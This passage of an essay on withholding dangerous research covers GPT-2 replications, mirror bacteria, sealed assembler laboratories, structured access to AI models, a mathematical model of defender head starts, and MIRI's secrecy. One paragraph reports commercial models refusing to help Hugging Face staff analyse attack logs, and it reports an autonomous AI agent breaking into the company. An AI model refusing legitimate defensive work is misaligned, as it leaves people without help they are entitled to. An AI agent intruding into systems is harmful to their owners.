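Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had made his own full-sized version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He had trained it on chips that Google lent to researchers for free. After talking to staff at OpenAI and others who worried about AI, he decided not to publish it. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he had come to think that researchers needed a habit of caution before somebody made a model that was. Tests had also shown that his version was much weaker than OpenAI's, so he was giving up less than he had expected by withholding it.

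Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University did publish a full-sized copy, on 22 August, after using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to make it. They argued that many other people could do the same, so withholding the model would not keep it from anyone determined to misuse it, while publishing it would help researchers learn to detect machine-written text. Their release shortened OpenAI's head start over the public from 264 days to 189.

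The Brown release did little visible harm, and in November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the case is a poor test of how people would behave with a truly dangerous model. But it illustrates fairly well how restraint by individuals tends to fail, because Leahy's decision would have mattered only if everyone else who could copy GPT-2 had made the same one.

### Mirror bacteria, since 2024

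Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite arrangement throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that few natural predators could eat it, so it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They urged researchers not to build one and funders not to pay for it. Several had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

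The physicists had relied on secrecy, but these scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages on the danger of mirror bacteria and asked others not to make them. They thought mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away, which gave them time to argue in public. If nobody builds one, insiders will have no finished recipe to leak.

In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells. By October 2026 nobody had publicly reported making one, but there had been little opportunity to do so, and the restraint still depended mainly on scientists and funders choosing to observe it. The main dispute is over where research should stop. The scientists who warned about mirror cells in 2024 did not object to individual mirror molecules, which could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists who want to mass-produce such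 drugs would like a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, but building one would also be one of the largest steps towards a mirror cell.

An agreement not to build an assembler would face the same problem. Chemists and chip makers have ordinary reasons to want better ways to place atoms, and each improvement would bring an assembler closer.

### Letting people use the technology without having it

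Complete secrecy deprives everyone of a technology's benefits, so several writers have looked for a compromise between secrecy and open release. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed sealed assembler laboratories. Each would be a tiny workspace with strong walls, controlled from a computer outside. Users could send in instructions and get back results, but no assembler could leave, and the laboratory would destroy its contents if anyone tried to break in. Inventors could test almost any design inside. People could then manufacture the safe designs with limited assemblers, which could build only certain things.

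This weakens the premise that many people would have access to the secret. Millions could use assemblers while only the makers of the sealed laboratories had plans for an unrestricted one. But those makers could leak the plans, and information can leave the laboratory even if matter can't. A user could perfect a weapon inside and publish the design, which would be useless until someone else had an unrestricted assembler to build it. Yudkowsky saw this danger in published weapon designs.

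Structured access to AI follows the same principle. Schuett and colleagues suggest making it the normal way to deploy powerful models, because it lets outsiders use and study a system while the developer can still check who its customers are and cut them off. This weakens two premises of the leak argument, because fewer people can copy the secret and the developer can withdraw access, as OpenAI did in the Sora protest. Neither advantage applies to the developer's own staff.

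In 2026 developers also began to reserve their models' strongest cyber capabilities for selected users. Anthropic restricted Mythos partly so that selected organisations could repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. A leaked model will find fewer flaws to exploit if defenders have already repaired them, which weakens the premise that recipients can use what leaks, at least for cyberattacks. A head start would not help against a pathogen that no vaccine could stop. Each selected organisation also adds its employees and contractors to the people who might misuse the model.

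These restrictions also affect defenders who are not on the list. Commey gives the example of Hugging Face, which an autonomous AI agent broke into in July 2026. The company's staff wanted AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which their safeguards treated as a request for help with hacking. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on commercial services, but advised defenders to have an approved model of their own in reserve.

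### When does withholding help?

In a 2011 paper, Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished several kinds. A data hazard is a specific piece of information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as the idea that a chain reaction could power a bomb. An attention hazard arises when people point to something already known that an attacker might have overlooked.

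By 1939 the idea of an atomic bomb was public, so the physicists could protect only the data. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria accepted an idea hazard and an attention hazard to stop others from producing the data. Their warning could in principle inspire somebody. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. But a terrorist who reads the warning still can't make mirror bacteria, whereas a well-intentioned laboratory that hadn't heard it might have made them.

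Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper on openness. He expected that publishing AI research would mostly be good in the short and medium term, because more people could use it, but he worried about the final stage of a race to build superhuman AI. If everyone publishes everything, the leading developer is only slightly ahead, so it cannot stop to check that its system is safe without losing the lead. With a year's lead, it could spend six months on extra testing and still be ahead. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods, which has less of this drawback. He also recognised that openness makes it harder for one group to monopolise the technology.

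In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked a narrower question: does publishing AI research help attackers or defenders more? They argued that attackers gain little from a paper if they would soon have discovered its contents anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if they can understand the problem, find a solution and get everyone to adopt it. Computer security researchers often publish software flaws because the company responsible can then fix them and send users the update. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against copying this habit uncritically, because many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions, which a software update can't fix.

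A design for an assembler would do badly on these criteria. Most recipients could not use it at first, which would limit the immediate harm, but defenders could not use it to prepare either. Drexler's active shields would be at least as hard to build as the weapons they were meant to stop.

### A model of who waits

In 2026, Commey modeled part of this reasoning mathematically, comparing four policies for an AI that could help both attackers and defenders. The developer can provide controlled access only, give selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights, release the weights immediately with safeguards, or release them with few restrictions. If the developer withholds the weights, the other parties look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, copy the AI's answers or download a rival's model.

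The main simplifying assumption is that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment, whatever the others do. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it has one after t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Releasing the weights raises this chance to 100%, an increase of e^(−λt). The table below gives the increase for one year, using Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers are people who would misuse the weights if they were free to download but would not go to much trouble to get them.

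| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year if the developer withholds | Added by releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. A spy agency may have stolen the weights while a hospital's IT department is still waiting for access. But this doesn't settle whether to release, because, as the last row shows, release gives the most to people who would otherwise have had nothing, and some of them are dangerous.

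The best policy then depends on how much harm each group would do, how much protection defenders would produce, and how bad it is that nobody can recall the weights. With Commey's illustrative values, giving selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years is slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of other values. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. For example, controlled access was best in 7.7% of a narrower set of combinations and in 32.3% of a wider one.

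The model is more useful for showing what a head start has to accomplish. Defenders benefit from it only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts T years, the chance of this is:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Suppose defenders need about five months on average, so μ is 2.5, and attackers need about a year. A one-year head start then succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, it succeeds 11% of the time. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If attackers waited for such a model and needed 5.5 months on average, defenders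 who need about five months would succeed about 53% of the time.

The assumption that groups find substitutes independently does not fit well with the kind of leak most relevant here, in which somebody posts the weights on a public website and attackers and defenders get them on the same day. Commey counts leaks among the ways to obtain a substitute, but acknowledges that the model excludes events that affect everyone at once. A public leak would end any head start for all parties simultaneously, and it would then matter who could act on the weights fastest.

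### MIRI's private research and the price of secrecy

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on making advanced AI safe. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most new results private by default and publish a result only if it decided that publication would help. Most scientific organisations publish by default. MIRI feared that an insight into how to make AI safe could also help somebody build a more powerful AI. Soares also argued that researchers think more freely if they don't have to consider whether each new idea will be safe to publish.

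The policy leaves fewer published ideas that a reckless project could use. It also had drawbacks, which MIRI acknowledged. Donors and potential recruits had to trust the institute without seeing most of its work, and outside researchers could not correct its mistakes or build on its successes. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that its private research had largely failed. Outsiders had little way to judge whether the ideas had been bad or whether other people's criticism might have saved them. By 2024 the institute had made public communication its priority and was urging governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

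Wartime physics shows more concretely how secrecy can let errors persist. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Germany and Fermi in America burned samples of graphite within two weeks of each other to see how many neutrons the ash absorbed. Park and colleagues found that both were puzzled because the ash absorbed less than half as much as it should have. This happened because boron escaped during burning. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, measured the boron in Bothe's graphite a few months later, but the German army sent reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of the result directly. Both countries also relied throughout the war on the same inaccurate figure for how carbon scatters neutrons. Open publication might have exposed these mistakes sooner, though it would have done so for both sides.

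Secrecy could do more harm in AI safety. If a secret project's developers misunderstand their own system, outsiders may have no chance to notice before it does harm. Developers can reduce this risk by giving independent researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get, but each researcher then becomes another insider who could leak information.

### Why restraint runs out

The most basic limit on withholding results is that other scientists can discover them independently. The groups in Paris and New York found fission neutrons within weeks of each other. While Turner's paper was unpublished, the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested in July 1940 that a reactor could produce a new material for bombs, and British physicists also thought of plutonium. After the war, the US government published the Smyth Report partly to show scientists what they could safely discuss.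 According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania used the report as a starting point for seminars. Without leaking anything, they used what they already knew to work out some of what it had left out.

Rediscovery also gets cheaper. Reproducing GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did it for $672 in 2024. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model with any given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. Withholding a model therefore delays others by months or years, and the developer or its allies have to do something useful in that time.

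Rivals who keep publishing can shorten that period further. Fermi saw no point in silence once the French had published. The same argument applies to an American developer that withholds a model when a Chinese company publishes one nearly as good. Szilard replied to Fermi that the Americans should stay silent anyway, because they could then read Joliot-Curie's results while he could not read theirs, and he would eventually have to stop publishing too. This is plausible when the silent group is far ahead, but less so when the other side is happy to publish, as companies are if they want customers to adopt their models.

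Finally, scientists' careers depend on publication. In 1939, Szilard told a government committee that a physicist who had not yet made a name should not have to sacrifice a publication without compensation. He suggested a special fund to supplement these physicists' salaries, but the committee did nothing. Szilard and Breit both proposed delaying publication and printing papers with their original dates, which costs nothing and preserves credit for being first. But this works only if the secret eventually becomes safe to publish, and an assembler design might never be safe.

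### Can holding back earn prestige?

People who withhold their work can be admired for it, but the cases suggest that this happens only if others know what they withheld. The strongest example is plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues sent the *Physical Review* a paper on the new element in January 1941, and Seaborg's group sent another in March. The journal printed both in April 1946, as APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) recounts. Despite the five-year delay, Seaborg and McMillan still shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. However, they were rewarded for the discovery, which the war had made famous, and not for keeping it secret.

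Leahy came closer to earning prestige for restraint itself. His essay explaining why he would not publish made him better known among people worried about AI than releasing a weak copy of GPT-2 probably would have. In 2020 he nevertheless helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published large language models openly, and he later co-founded Conjecture, an AI company that has published a policy on handling dangerous information. Gokaslan and Cohen also received press attention, so in 2019 an ambitious young researcher could get noticed by releasing a model or by withholding one.

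The mirror-life scientists won respect by announcing in a leading journal that they would give up something they might have built. The flu researchers won much less admiration for their year-long pause, perhaps because it looked like a response to public criticism. Fouchier and Kawaoka became famous for their experiments.

A drawback of prestige for restraint is that scientists have to reveal what they have to claim it. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release brought the model enormous publicity, and critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get it. Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible and worth copying. Szilard's group avoided this problem in 1940 by saying nothing, but its members got no credit until after the war.

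Admiration for restraint can discourage inventors from releasing their own work, but it does much less to deter an insider who could leak somebody else's secret. Nobody sees a systems administrator decide not to copy the weights, and an administrator who boasted about it would look suspicious. A developer that wants its staff to keep a secret therefore still has to rely on their loyalty, their fear of punishment and limits on what they can copy.
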